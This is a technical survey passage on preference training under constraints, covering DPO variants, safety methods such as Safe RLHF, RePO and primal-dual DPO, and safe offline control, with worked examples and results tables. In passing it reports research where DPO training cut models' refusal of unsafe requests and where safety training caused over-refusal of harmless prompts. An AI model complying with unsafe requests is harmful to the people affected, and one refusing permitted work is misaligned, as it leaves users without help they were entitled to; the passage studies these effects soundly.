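Suppose a policy can produce three outputs. Output a is feasible, while b and c are infeasible. The training data consist of one mixed pair, in which a is preferred to b. The table compares the reference policy with two policies that training might produce, using β = 1.

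| Policy | a | b | c | Total infeasible | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.693 |
| Bad | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.9 | 0.007 |
| Good | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.007 |

The bad policy halves the probability of a but divides that of b by 300. The odds of a against b therefore rise by a factor of 150, and $u$ = ln 150 = 5.01. The good policy has the same odds, and so the same loss, but violates the constraint one-ninth as often.

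Adding a margin does not distinguish the two policies, because the margin also acts on $u$. With SafeDPO's margin of 10, both have a loss of 5.00. A squared loss with a target of 5 is close to zero for both. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes this objection to IPO, which limits how far the ratio of winner to loser can move but does not limit how far their individual probabilities can move.

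A second pair, with a preferred to c, would expose the problem, because the bad policy's loss on that pair is 1.53, more than double the starting value. The theory behind these losses assumes such coverage. The proof that IPO has a single optimum, for instance, requires comparisons drawn from every output the reference policy can produce, and no real dataset comes close to covering them all.

The pair holds much more probability in the example than it would in a real language model. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Nearly all the probability lies outside the pair before and after training, so violations do not necessarily become more likely when the winner becomes less probable. The change in the violation rate depends mainly on how an update on the two answers affects the probabilities of all the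 others.

### Why a certain label can make this worse

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) examines the case where one output is always preferred to another. The Bradley–Terry model then requires an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy gives the other output zero probability whatever the value of β. Regularisation towards the reference policy therefore weakens as preferences become more certain.

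A hard constraint requires the probability of b to be zero. But training never reaches a point where it should stop, so any side effect on c keeps growing. Suppose the network has a single parameter θ, which multiplies the odds of a against b by $e^{\theta}$ and those of c against b by $e^{2\theta}$. If a won only 60% of comparisons with b, the loss would be lowest at θ = 0.41, where 83% of outputs are infeasible, slightly more than at the start. If a always wins, θ rises without limit, and 99.7% of outputs are infeasible by the time the loss reaches 0.007.

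Ordinary preferences can produce the same behaviour when labels are scarce. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three independent labels all favour it in 51% of cases, and a single label always makes the preference look certain. Mixed pairs are different because more labels would not reveal a minority view.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Several teams had noticed that DPO often makes the preferred answer less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this "likelihood displacement" and were the first to show that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning.

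Their simplest test used a single prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token answers. After brief training on the preferred token, they applied DPO to a single pair. In every setting, the preferred token's probability fell during DPO, and the largest drop, averaged over ten runs, ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of it went to variants such as "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and versions of "Yes" became more likely.

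The cause is how a network represents words. Suppose one number describes how affirmative each word is: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". To favour "No" over "Never", a gradient step moves the network's internal state upwards, from −1.5 towards −1. "No" gains on "Never", but "Yes" gains on both. Real networks use thousands of numbers per word and also adjust the words' own representations, but the principle is the same. If the winner and loser are similar, the difference between them contains little information about the winner and may point towards another word.

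Razin and colleagues then trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals always ranked above non-refusals, and a reward model ranked pairs of the same type. If refusals count as feasible outputs, these rankings follow the feasibility-first order. Yet on the training requests, DPO reduced the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out requests fell by similar amounts.

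For more than 70% of requests, both answers were refusals. Training only on these pairs reduced the refusal rate as much as training on all pairs, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals. Pairs that mixed a refusal with a non-refusal were therefore not the main cause. To measure the risk, Razin and colleagues developed a similarity score based on the network's internal states for the two answers. Mixed pairs tended to score lower than the others. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores raised the refusal rate instead of reducing it. Keeping up to 15% worked similarly, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again.

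When the label is certain, training therefore keeps pushing the two outputs' probabilities apart, while the similarity of the outputs affects where the probability goes. Refusing and complying are usually easy to tell apart, but the outputs in other mixed pairs may be much more alike. For example, swapping two stops can make a late tour punctual, and one wrong ingredient can make an answer about wasps dangerous. Nobody has measured displacement on such pairs.

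Displacement does not necessarily undo safety training. SafeDPO made newly generated answers much safer, even though its data included pairs of two safe answers, which can cause displacement. Some probability may have moved to refusals that were not in any pair. Such refusals would look like safety on harmful prompts and over-refusal on harmless ones.

### What the later analyses add

Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *C2-DPO* that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that penalises departures from the reference policy only for outputs in the training pairs. Under that objective, a training output, whether winner or loser, falls to at most 37% of its reference probability if some output outside the pairs has at least as high a reward. The original objective leads to the same loss but has no such incentive, so the result shows that the loss permits this drop, not that training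 must cause it.

It does not predict the bad policy either. If c is the only output outside the pair and has a lower reward than a, the condition fails for a. If a better feasible output exists, this objective moves the lost probability to it. But the loss contains no information about the rewards of absent outputs, so it does not steer probability towards the better ones. Asadi and colleagues say it remains unclear which kinds of unseen answers gain probability.

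In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) observed the loss of probability directly. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences. Under DPO, both the winner and the loser became less probable. Training for so long on so little data makes the effect easy to see but gives little evidence of its size in normal use.

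Better labels would not remove the problem, according to *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025). A network with limited parameters can't represent every possible set of rewards, so DPO finds the closest set it can represent. The number of comparisons for each pair determines which set is closest. This problem, called misspecification, can occur even with unlimited data and perfectly accurate preferences.

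Their example has three outputs with rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy starts by producing each a third of the time, and its single parameter can only raise the probability of the first while lowering that of the second, or the reverse. Nearly all comparisons are between the first and the third. If the data contain no others and β = 1, DPO fits them perfectly by giving the outputs probabilities of 67%, 9% and 24%. The second output, which has the highest reward, loses most of its probability, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If only the second output were feasible, training on correctly ranked infeasible outputs would raise the violation rate from 67% to 91%.

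More comparisons of the same pair would not help, but comparisons that include the best output could. Gopalan and colleagues instead propose AuxDPO, which adds variables to the loss to compensate for rewards the network can't represent. AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO, but the tests did not measure constraint violations.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, look at the starting point. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, maximises the reward minus the KL penalty, the objective from which DPO is derived. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the probabilities that the reference policy gives the winner and the loser, and let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be their rewards. The optimal policy for this objective favours the winner only if

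$$\log\frac{p_l}{p_w} < \frac{r_w - r_l}{\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 1, this fails if the reference policy makes the loser more than about 22,000 times as probable as the winner. Over 100 tokens, a difference of about 10% per token is enough to reach that ratio.

The derivation of DPO holds whichever output the optimal policy makes more likely, and with Bradley–Terry preferences and full coverage, DPO and RLHF share an optimum even when the condition fails. The condition only determines whether that optimum makes the winner more likely than the loser. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that the two methods pursue different objectives when the condition fails.

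For a mixed pair under a hard constraint, the reward difference is infinite and the condition always holds, but training can still stop too early. Suppose the reference policy favours an unsafe answer by 60 in log-probability. With β = 0.1, reducing that gap by 50 raises $u$ to 5, where DPO's gradient weight is only 0.7%. The unsafe answer is still about 22,000 times as probable as the safe one. SafeDPO's margin of 10 helps by keeping the gradient weight high well past that point.

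Yang and colleagues propose CPO, which adds a margin that depends on the reference probabilities and is meant to make the winner more probable than the loser. This would not rule out the bad policy in the three-output example, because that policy already makes output a 100 times as probable as output b. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO beat DPO by 32.6% to 28.9% on Arena-Hard and by a smaller amount on AlpacaEval 2, but neither benchmark measures violations.

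### New samples from the current policy

Sampling again during training is the most direct fix for the three-output example, because c is drawn more often as its probability grows. Among 50 samples from the bad policy, the chance of drawing both a and c is 99.5%. UCPO would then use a as its anchor and lower c's probability.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses the role of sampling in IPO separately from the role of the reference policy. At the IPO optimum, an output gains probability according to its chance of beating an output drawn for comparison. If those draws include c, and b and c tie, a's chance of winning is 0.5 higher than that of either infeasible output. With a regularisation strength of 0.1, the optimal policy then produces infeasible outputs 2.6% of the time. If c never appears, the loss does not determine c's probability.

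The correction depends on output a staying likely enough to be sampled. If its probability falls to 0.1%, a batch of 50 outputs contains it only 5% of the time, and in most batches the policy can learn only how to rank violations against each other.

Razin and colleagues drew the pairs from the policy only once, before training started, and refusals still collapsed. If they had sampled again as the models became more compliant, more pairs would have ranked a refusal above a harmful answer. This might have stopped the decline in refusals, but they did not test it.

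UCPO samples new tours at every update, but Fang and colleagues did not compare this with training on a fixed set of pairs, so their results do not show how much of the fall in unsolved instances came from resampling.

### Raising the probability of the winner

With fixed pairs, a common remedy is to add −α log π(a) to the loss, which rewards the policy for making the winner itself more probable. The next table compares this with two other changes to DPO. BDPO (Cho et al.) limits the benefit of suppressing the loser, and C2-DPO (Asadi et al.) penalises changes in the pair's combined probability. Each column gives the loss for one of the three policies from the first table, with β = 1.

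| Loss | Reference, 80% infeasible | Bad, 90% infeasible | Good, 10% infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 0.1 | 0.854 | 0.237 | 0.017 |
| DPO with likelihood term, α = 1 | 2.303 | 2.309 | 0.112 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.695 | 0.108 |
| C2-DPO, logarithmic, λ = 0.0002 | 0.693 | 0.015 | 0.007 |

The likelihood term makes the good policy better than the bad one at any positive α. Raising the probability of a also leaves less for c, since all probabilities add up to 1. But the bad policy still improves on the reference when α is below 0.99, so training may still pass through the bad policy if the term is weak.

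A strong likelihood term can move the policy far from the reference. Cho and colleagues point out that DPO's push on the winner is at most β and fades as the gap grows, whereas the likelihood term's push stays at α. With the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the likelihood term is at least ten times as strong. In their Qwen run, it drove the winner's probability towards 100% and the policy moved far from the reference.

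Razin and colleagues found that adding a likelihood term to the loss prevented the drop in refusal rates that DPO had caused, but removing preference pairs with similar responses raised them more.

DPOP, another variant, penalises the policy only if the winner falls below its reference probability. In the example, it could leave a at 0.2 and move all of b's probability to c, so violations would stay at 80%. Cho and colleagues ran a small test with four possible answers per prompt. DPOP kept the winner's probability from falling but sometimes barely raised it, and answers outside the pair gained probability.

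### BDPO: a limit on what suppressing the loser can achieve

BDPO, short for Bounded-DPO, replaces the loser's probability in the loss with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x).$$

With λ = 0.5, the mixture for b cannot fall below 0.15, even if the policy stops producing b. Any further reduction in the loss has to come from raising a. Cho and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, the loss is lowest when the winner has probability 1 and the loser 0.

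They also prove that if every training step lowers the loss, the winner keeps at least (1−λ) times its reference probability. In the example this floor is 0.1, so up to 90% of outputs could still be infeasible. The guarantee just rules out the bad policy in the table, because its loss is slightly above the starting value. But raising a from 0.100 to 0.101 and lowering c to match reduces the loss to 0.690. The guarantee allows this new policy, although 89.9% of its outputs are infeasible.

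A low BDPO loss is more informative than the floor. For this pair with β = 1, a loss of $L$ means that output a has a probability of at least $0.1/(e^L-1)$. A loss of 0.2 therefore guarantees that at least 45% of outputs are feasible, whereas a DPO loss of 0.2 gives no such guarantee. This doesn't carry over to long answers, where the winner's probability remains negligible even after a large relative gain.

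Cho and colleagues trained models with BDPO on general preferences and on reasoning data. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with BDPO scored 74.3 on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 72.7 with DPO. The 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 27.2 with BDPO and 25.3 with DPO on IFEval, and 30.0 and 27.5 on the mathematics test GSM8K. Each configuration was run once, so some of these differences could be chance. IFEval comes closest to a constraint test, because a program can check instructions such as a minimum length, but the training pairs did not consistently rank compliant answers above non-compliant ones. Cho and colleagues did not test safety.

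### C2-DPO: holding the pair's probability in place

Asadi and colleagues propose two constraints on how the probabilities of the winner and loser can change. The identity constraint keeps their sum at its reference value. In the example, the probabilities of a and b must add up to 0.5, so c stays at 0.5. The probability of a violation can't rise as long as a becomes more likely relative to b, but it can't fall below 50% either, because the policy can only move probability from b to a.

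The logarithmic constraint keeps the product of the two probabilities fixed, so the winner's probability must rise by the same factor by which the loser's falls. If a doubles to 0.4, b halves to 0.15 and c drops to 0.45. This can continue until a reaches 0.936, b 0.064 and c zero. If training satisfied this constraint exactly, it would reduce violations in the example from 80% to 6.4%.

In practice, C2-DPO adds a penalty for breaking the constraint and does not enforce it. The logarithmic version adds

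$$\lambda\,\big[s(y_w)+s(y_l)\big]^2$$

to the DPO loss, where $s$ is again the log-probability relative to the reference. For the bad policy, the bracket is −6.4. With the paper's setting of λ = 0.0002, the penalty is only 0.008, while the DPO loss has fallen by 0.687. The penalty would need to be about 84 times as strong to make the bad policy worse than the reference. For long answers the same setting does more, because changes in log-probability are larger. If the two changes add up to −200, the penalty is 8.

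Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with four versions of C2-DPO. They had another language model compare the answers with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts, and repeated this with ten random seeds. All four versions beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best. C2-DPO also beat DPO with a 13-billion-parameter model and on summaries of Reddit posts. All of these experiments used general preference data, and none measured how often a policy breaks a constraint.

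## Is a strict ranking better than a penalty or a cost limit?

A strict ranking is the right choice when no gain in quality can make up for a violation. For example, a shorter route is no use to a ship if it runs aground in a shallow harbour. Many constraints are softer. Suppose a delivery company refunds one unit of money per minute of lateness and pays one unit per unit of distance. Tour C then costs it 85 and tour A costs 100. A strict ranking still puts A first, so the company drives 20 units further to save a refund of 5. A penalty would correctly favour C, because the violation has a known price.

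An expected-cost constraint suits harms where only the total matters. For example, a fleet with a yearly emissions allowance can let one van exceed its share if the others stay below theirs. Several safety methods for language models also limit an average, which is harder to justify because a harmless answer to one person doesn't help someone else who received a dangerous one.

### How safe outputs pay for unsafe ones

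Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) set the pattern for these methods. It trains one model to score helpfulness, $R$, and another to score harm, the cost $C$, where a positive $C$ means unsafe. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average of $R - \lambda C$, minus the usual KL penalty. The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls once it is below, so a cost limit is a penalty whose weight adjusts during training.

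Suppose 90% of a policy's answers have a cost of −1 and 10% have a cost of +5. The average is −0.4, so the policy meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is unsafe. λ then falls, and training concentrates on helpfulness. A stricter limit of −0.5 would rule out this policy, but the policy could meet that limit too if its safe answers became more cautious. If each safe answer had a cost of −2, the average would drop to −1.3, and 10% of answers would still be unsafe.

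This can happen only because safe answers have negative costs. If every safe answer has a cost of 0 and every unsafe one a cost of 1, the average cost equals the share of answers that are unsafe, so a limit of 0.01 allows at most 1% of answers to be unsafe.

Two methods from 2024 replaced the reinforcement learning with DPO and kept the limit on the average. Constrained DPO, from *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), ranks answers by $R - \lambda C$ and needs a new preference dataset for each value of λ. It also still needs the reward and cost models. SACPO, from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), needs neither model. It trains for helpfulness first and then for safety, which works because the optimal policy splits into two factors:

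$$\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(R-\lambda C)/\beta} = \big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}\big)\, e^{-\lambda C/\beta}.$$

The helpfulness step produces the policy in the bracket, up to a constant, and the safety step uses it as the reference policy. The developer has to choose λ in advance.

### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named the problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. Their method, RePO, replaces the cost $C$ with $C^+ = \max(C, 0)$, so a safe answer has a cost of zero however cautious it is. In the example above, the average of $C^+$ is 0.5. This average can reach zero only if every answer is safe, so limiting it to zero is a hard constraint.

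In each batch of sampled answers, RePO trains on the safe ones for helpfulness alone and on the unsafe ones for helpfulness minus λ times harm. After each batch, λ increases by an amount proportional to the average of $C^+$, up to a cap. The usual theory behind Safe RLHF's adjustable weight requires some policy whose average cost is strictly below the limit. No such policy exists here, because $C^+$ cannot be negative, so Peng and colleagues treat λ as a penalty weight that never decreases.

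RePO follows the feasibility-first order only in part. It compares two safe answers on helpfulness alone, as the order requires, whereas Safe RLHF also rewards extra caution, giving a safe answer with a cost of −10 an advantage of 9λ over one with a cost of −1. But RePO ranks a safe answer above a more helpful unsafe one only if λ is large enough, and it barely penalises a slightly unsafe answer.

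To show the effect of compensation, Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training under the expected-cost constraint made it no safer, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe answers. They then compared complete methods on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts:

| Policy | Alpaca-7B: average cost | Safe | Change in helpfulness | Llama-3.2-3B: average cost | Safe | Change in helpfulness |
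|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.24 | 44.0% | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | – |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | −0.71 | −6.92 | 76.7% | −1.20 |
| SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | −0.19 | 4.12 | 53.7% | +2.90 |
| RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | +1.01 | −12.43 | 91.5% | +0.16 |

The Safe RLHF row for Llama shows compensation clearly, because the average cost is far below zero yet 23% of the answers are unsafe. RePO has the highest share of safe answers on both models and is the only safety method in the table that improved helpfulness on Alpaca.

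RePO was trained against the same reward and cost models that produced these scores, so some of its lead could come from overfitting to them. GPT-4 also rated RePO the safest on both models when judging answers to a mostly different set of prompts. But it rated fewer answers safe overall and put SACPO ahead of Safe RLHF on Alpaca, with 72.0% of answers rated safe for RePO, 59.5% for SACPO and 51.2% for Safe RLHF. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, Peng and colleagues also attribute overly restrictive answers to compensation, but these tests don't measure over-refusal.

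### Primal-dual DPO and the adjustable budget

Some developers want to choose how much harm to accept in exchange for helpfulness. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, keep the expected-cost constraint for this purpose and train in two steps. Ordinary DPO on the helpfulness labels produces a policy $\pi_1$. A second policy $\pi$ then learns from harm labels. If $y_a$ is the less harmful answer in a pair and $y_b$ the more harmful one, the loss simplifies to

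$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_a \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_a \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_b \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_b \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

This is DPO with $\pi_1$ as the reference policy and β/λ in place of β. A larger λ lets the policy move further from $\pi_1$ and so gives harm more influence. Wei and colleagues present the loss as different from SACPO's, but if SACPO uses DPO for its safety step, the two losses are identical for any fixed λ. Primal-dual DPO adds a way to find λ. It estimates the current policy's average cost from a fixed set of labelled answers, raises λ if the estimate exceeds the limit, lowers λ otherwise, and trains again.

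It also has guarantees that earlier methods of this type lack. After $K$ rounds, the method outputs an equal mixture of the $K$ policies. Wei and colleagues bound how far the mixture's regularised reward can fall short of the best possible and how far its average cost can exceed the limit. One part of each bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. The rest depends on the number of cost labels and on how well the preference data cover the answers that matter, so the bounds explicitly account for the coverage gaps that can mislead DPO.

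An online version removes the dependence on coverage by collecting new comparisons and giving a bonus to poorly covered answers. Wei and colleagues have tested it only in a simulation with 30 contexts and 10 actions. All the guarantees are for a table with a separate entry for each answer, not for a neural network. They also limit only the average cost, so low-cost answers can still compensate for high-cost ones.

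The adjustable limit worked smoothly in practice. Starting from a policy trained with λ = 2, Wei and colleagues needed less than an hour of extra training per setting. As they raised the limit from 1.16 to 1.40, the average harmlessness score (the average cost with its sign reversed) fell from 12.2 to 0.8 and helpfulness rose from 1.4 to 8.1. A developer could therefore use the same labels to train one policy for a children's service and a more permissive one for a toxicology laboratory. But the limit is hard to interpret. A limit of 1.20 on the training estimate gave an average cost of −10.1 on the cost model used for testing, so developers have to find the right value by trial and error.

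Once each answer is labelled safe or unsafe, a strict ranking has no penalty weight or cost limit to set. A developer can still move the line between safe and unsafe, but that requires labels for how harmful each answer is.

Wei and colleagues also compared several methods on two newer models. The table gives average scores on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, and higher is better in every column.

| Policy | Llama3-8B: harmlessness | Helpfulness | Qwen2.5-7B: harmlessness | Helpfulness |
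|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.9 | −5.3 | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| SACPO | −0.2 | −1.4 | 6.8 | 2.3 |
| SafeDPO | 13.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Primal-dual DPO, λ = 1 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| Primal-dual DPO, λ = 3 | 13.6 | 2.6 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Primal-dual IPO, λ = 0.75 | 16.1 | 6.2 | 17.1 | 3.2 |

In Wei and colleagues' comparison, primal-dual DPO with λ = 3 was about as harmless as SafeDPO and more helpful. This is not clear evidence against the strict order that Kim and colleagues built into SafeDPO, because Wei and colleagues report the average cost but not the share of unsafe answers. Low-cost answers can offset unsafe ones in an average, so a policy could match SafeDPO's average cost and still give more unsafe answers.

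SACPO's scores also suggest that results depend heavily on training settings. On Qwen it came fairly close to primal-dual DPO, as expected from their shared loss, but on Llama it was far less safe. SACPO's listed batch size is four times as large, which may explain part of the gap. Primal-dual IPO, the squared-loss version, did best on both models, but it had more information because it samples answers before training and compares them repeatedly.

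### LexiSafe trains for safety and reward in phases

Safety can also take priority when ranking whole policies instead of single outputs. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank policies this way for controllers that learn from recorded trajectories, without new trials. Any policy whose average cost is within a budget ranks above any policy that exceeds it, and reward decides the order among those within the budget. They call this lexicographic, but an individual trajectory may still exceed the budget if others stay far enough below it.

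LexiSafe uses no preference pairs. In the safety phase, it makes recorded actions more probable if they led to lower costs than usual in the same situation. In the reward phase, it trains the same network to favour actions with high rewards. This could undo the safety phase, so LexiSafe subtracts λ times an action's cost from its reward and adjusts λ to keep the average cost within the limit. LexiSafe therefore keeps the adjustable penalty of Safe RLHF and adds a safety phase before it.

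In the driving simulator MetaDrive, Yang and colleagues compared LexiSafe's phased training with fixed weights, counting crashes and speeding as separate costs. LexiSafe reduced crashes first, then speeding, and then improved reward while keeping both costs within their limits. It also worked with the two costs in the opposite order. The baseline subtracted a weighted sum of the costs from the reward, with a weight of 1 on speeding and 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 on crashes. None of these settings produced a satisfactory policy, and raising the weight on crashes did not reliably reduce them.

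A high enough penalty weight should reduce crashes at the optimum, so the baseline's failure comes from how it learns. LexiSafe learns separate estimates of future reward and of each future cost, while the baseline learns one estimate of their sum, in which a penalty of 5,000 may obscure everything else. LexiSafe also adjusts its weights during training. Yang and colleagues did not test a baseline with separate estimates and adjustable weights but no phases, which would show how much the phases contribute.

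The table shows their results on 12 simulated robot tasks as average reward and average cost. A cost below 1 is within the budget.

| Method | Velocity tasks: reward | Cost | Running and circling tasks: reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR (hard constraint) | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| LSPC-O (separate safety and reward models) | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| LexiSafe | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

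All three methods stayed within the cost budget on every task. LexiSafe earned much more reward than FISOR but used at least half the budget. On the velocity tasks, however, LSPC-O earned almost as much reward as LexiSafe with less than a quarter of the cost, so safety alone cannot explain FISOR's low reward on those tasks.

### EnerGNN: a strict order that made solutions worse

The strongest evidence against a strict ranking comes from *EnerGNN* (Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou, 2026), which trains a network to give each complete solution a score called its energy, where lower is better. A conventional solver then searches only the feasible solutions for the one with the lowest energy.

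One test of the strict order used combinatorial auctions. Each bidder offers a price for a bundle of items, no item can go to two bidders, and the seller wants to accept the most valuable set of bids. In the standard version, training gives the best feasible sets the lowest energy and gives each infeasible set a target energy that grows with the size of its violation. A poor feasible set may therefore rank below a slightly infeasible one. The strict version replaces these targets with a penalty on any infeasible set, unless its energy exceeds that of the worst feasible set in the training sample by a margin that also grows with the violation.

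| | Standard | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap to the optimum | 0.20% | 3.96% |
| Auctions solved to the exact optimum | 67% | 4% |
| Auctions within 1% of the optimum | 95% | 18% |
| Feasible solutions | 100% | 100% |

Triantafyllou and Papathanasiou conclude that complete separation is unnecessary when a solver enforces the constraints, but they do not explain why separation did so much damage. The reason may be the form of the score. Suppose bid P offers 6 for item 1, bid R offers 4 for item 2, and bid Q offers 9 for both. The best choice is P and R, for a total of 10. A score that adds up the prices of the accepted bids ranks every feasible set correctly, and the solver rules out the conflicting sets.

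If the strict order is imposed on a score that adds one number per bid, the infeasible set of P and Q must score worse than P alone, so accepting Q must worsen a set's score. It must also score worse than Q alone, so accepting P must worsen the score too. The conflict between Q and R has the same effect on R, so the solver would accept no bids. The version of EnerGNN in this test has an energy that is linear in its inputs, so it resembles such a score, though its inputs also include which items the accepted bids occupy. A more flexible network might manage both rankings at once, but the strict term was not tested on one.

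This result applies to systems in which a solver, a mask or a repair step guarantees feasibility. There the strict order has no benefit and can use capacity that the network needs to rank good solutions. The result applies less well to a policy that a user samples directly, because feasibility then depends on the ranking. In UCPO's experiments on delivery tours, dropping the strict order slightly increased the share of unsolved instances.

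The result also applies more to poor feasible solutions than to good ones, since both versions of EnerGNN rank the best feasible sets first. In the example of the four tours, the added pairs would be B over C and B over D, the two mixed pairs that UCPO leaves out. UCPO also failed more often when it paired every tour with every other. The two experiments differ in almost every other respect, but both suggest comparing infeasible outputs with only the best feasible one.

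### Near the boundary

If a constraint changes the best answer, the best feasible solution usually lies close to the limit. For example, the most valuable load for a van with a capacity of 1,000 kg probably weighs nearly that much, because a van with plenty of spare capacity could usually take another parcel. Excellent loads therefore have many infeasible neighbours. A valuable load of 1,010 kg may need only one swap to become an excellent feasible load, while a 400 kg load needs many additions to become as good. Deb's rules still rank the 400 kg load higher because it is feasible.

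This wastes information in a search algorithm, and researchers in evolutionary computation found ways to relax the rules. One is Runarsson and Yao's stochastic ranking, which sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours in the list and ignores violations in some comparisons, chosen at random. Tour C beats the punctual tour A in 45% of their direct comparisons, so short tours that are slightly late stay in the population for longer.

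The ε-constrained method, which Takahama and Sakai developed in the 2000s, uses a tolerance instead of chance. Any candidate whose violation is at most ε counts as feasible. With ε at 30 minutes, the four tours rank by length alone, in the order D, C, A, B. At 5 minutes, the order is C, A, B, D, and at zero it is A, B, C, D, as under Deb's rules. The usual schedule starts with a large ε and lowers it to zero during the run, so the search can cross infeasible regions early and still end with feasible solutions.

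Neither method transfers directly to preference training. An evolutionary search can discard its infeasible candidates at the end, but a trained policy keeps the probabilities it learned from its labels. If A beats C in only 55% of comparisons, DPO's loss is lowest when $u$ is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, which barely separates the two tours. The random draws would therefore have to stop before training ends.

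A shrinking tolerance ε fits better, because the labels are consistent at each stage and the last stage uses the strict order. It requires a measure of how large each violation is, and new pairs as ε changes. UCPO already measures how late each tour is and samples new tours at every update, but Fang and colleagues did not try a tolerance. A tolerance can't be applied to a fixed dataset with only safe and unsafe labels, because those labels don't record the size of a violation.

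### Which approach fits which problem?

If it is practical to guarantee feasible outputs with a solver or a mask, it makes sense to do that and train the model to rank feasible solutions by quality. The EnerGNN result is a reason not to also add a strict ranking of feasible outputs above infeasible ones.

Without such a guarantee, the choice depends mainly on the harm a violation does. A penalty is best when that harm can be measured in the same units as the reward, as with a refund for lateness. A cost limit is best when only the total matters, as with emissions or wear on a machine. If each output affects a different person, compliant outputs should be assigned a cost of zero so that they cannot offset violations, and the developer should check the share of outputs that violate the constraint as well as the average cost.

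A strict ranking is best when no gain in quality could justify a violation, or when nobody can say how large a gain would. It needs a reliable check and enough feasible outputs to learn from. If feasible outputs are rare, most comparisons are between two violations, so training depends on a graded measure of how bad each one is. If the labels are unreliable near the boundary, a strict ranking treats a borderline mistake as seriously as a flagrant one, whereas a penalty on the size of the violation gives it little weight. For a language model, over-refusal like that seen with SafeDPO is another drawback, and avoiding unsafe answers doesn't justify it when those answers would have done little harm.

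## Does it work for control, driving and molecular design?

A robot or a car builds its trajectory over many steps, and often only one or two of them cause a violation, so it is harder to learn from a label on the whole trajectory. Most control methods follow the feasibility-first order less closely than UCPO or SafeDPO because they limit violations only on average. One driving method keeps the strict order and applies it to groups of trajectories instead of pairs.

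The control methods below learn from recorded trajectories of simulated robots and cars in DSRL, a public benchmark. A robot might earn a reward for running fast or reaching a goal, and incur a cost for breaking a speed limit or touching a hazard. DSRL rescales costs so that the cost limit is 1, and rewards so that most results fall between 0 and 1.

### One bad step makes the whole trajectory a loser

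Gong, Kumar and Varakantham (2025), in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*, sort recorded trajectories into desirable ones, which are safe and earn a high reward, and undesirable ones, which are unsafe or earn a low reward. A classifier learns to tell the two apart, and its scores steer the policy towards desirable behaviour. The method is not feasibility-first, because it groups safe trajectories that earn a low reward with unsafe ones. Of the four delivery tours, A might count as desirable, while B, which is punctual but long, would be grouped with the late tours C and D.

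Labelling whole trajectories also creates a credit problem. Suppose a warehouse robot takes five steps and hits a shelf on the third.

| Step | Action | Effect of labelling the whole trajectory unsafe | Effect of blaming only the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave the dock | Less likely | None |
| 2 | Enter the aisle | Less likely | None |
| 3 | Cut the corner and hit a shelf | Less likely | Less likely |
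| 4 | Steer back into the aisle | Less likely | None |
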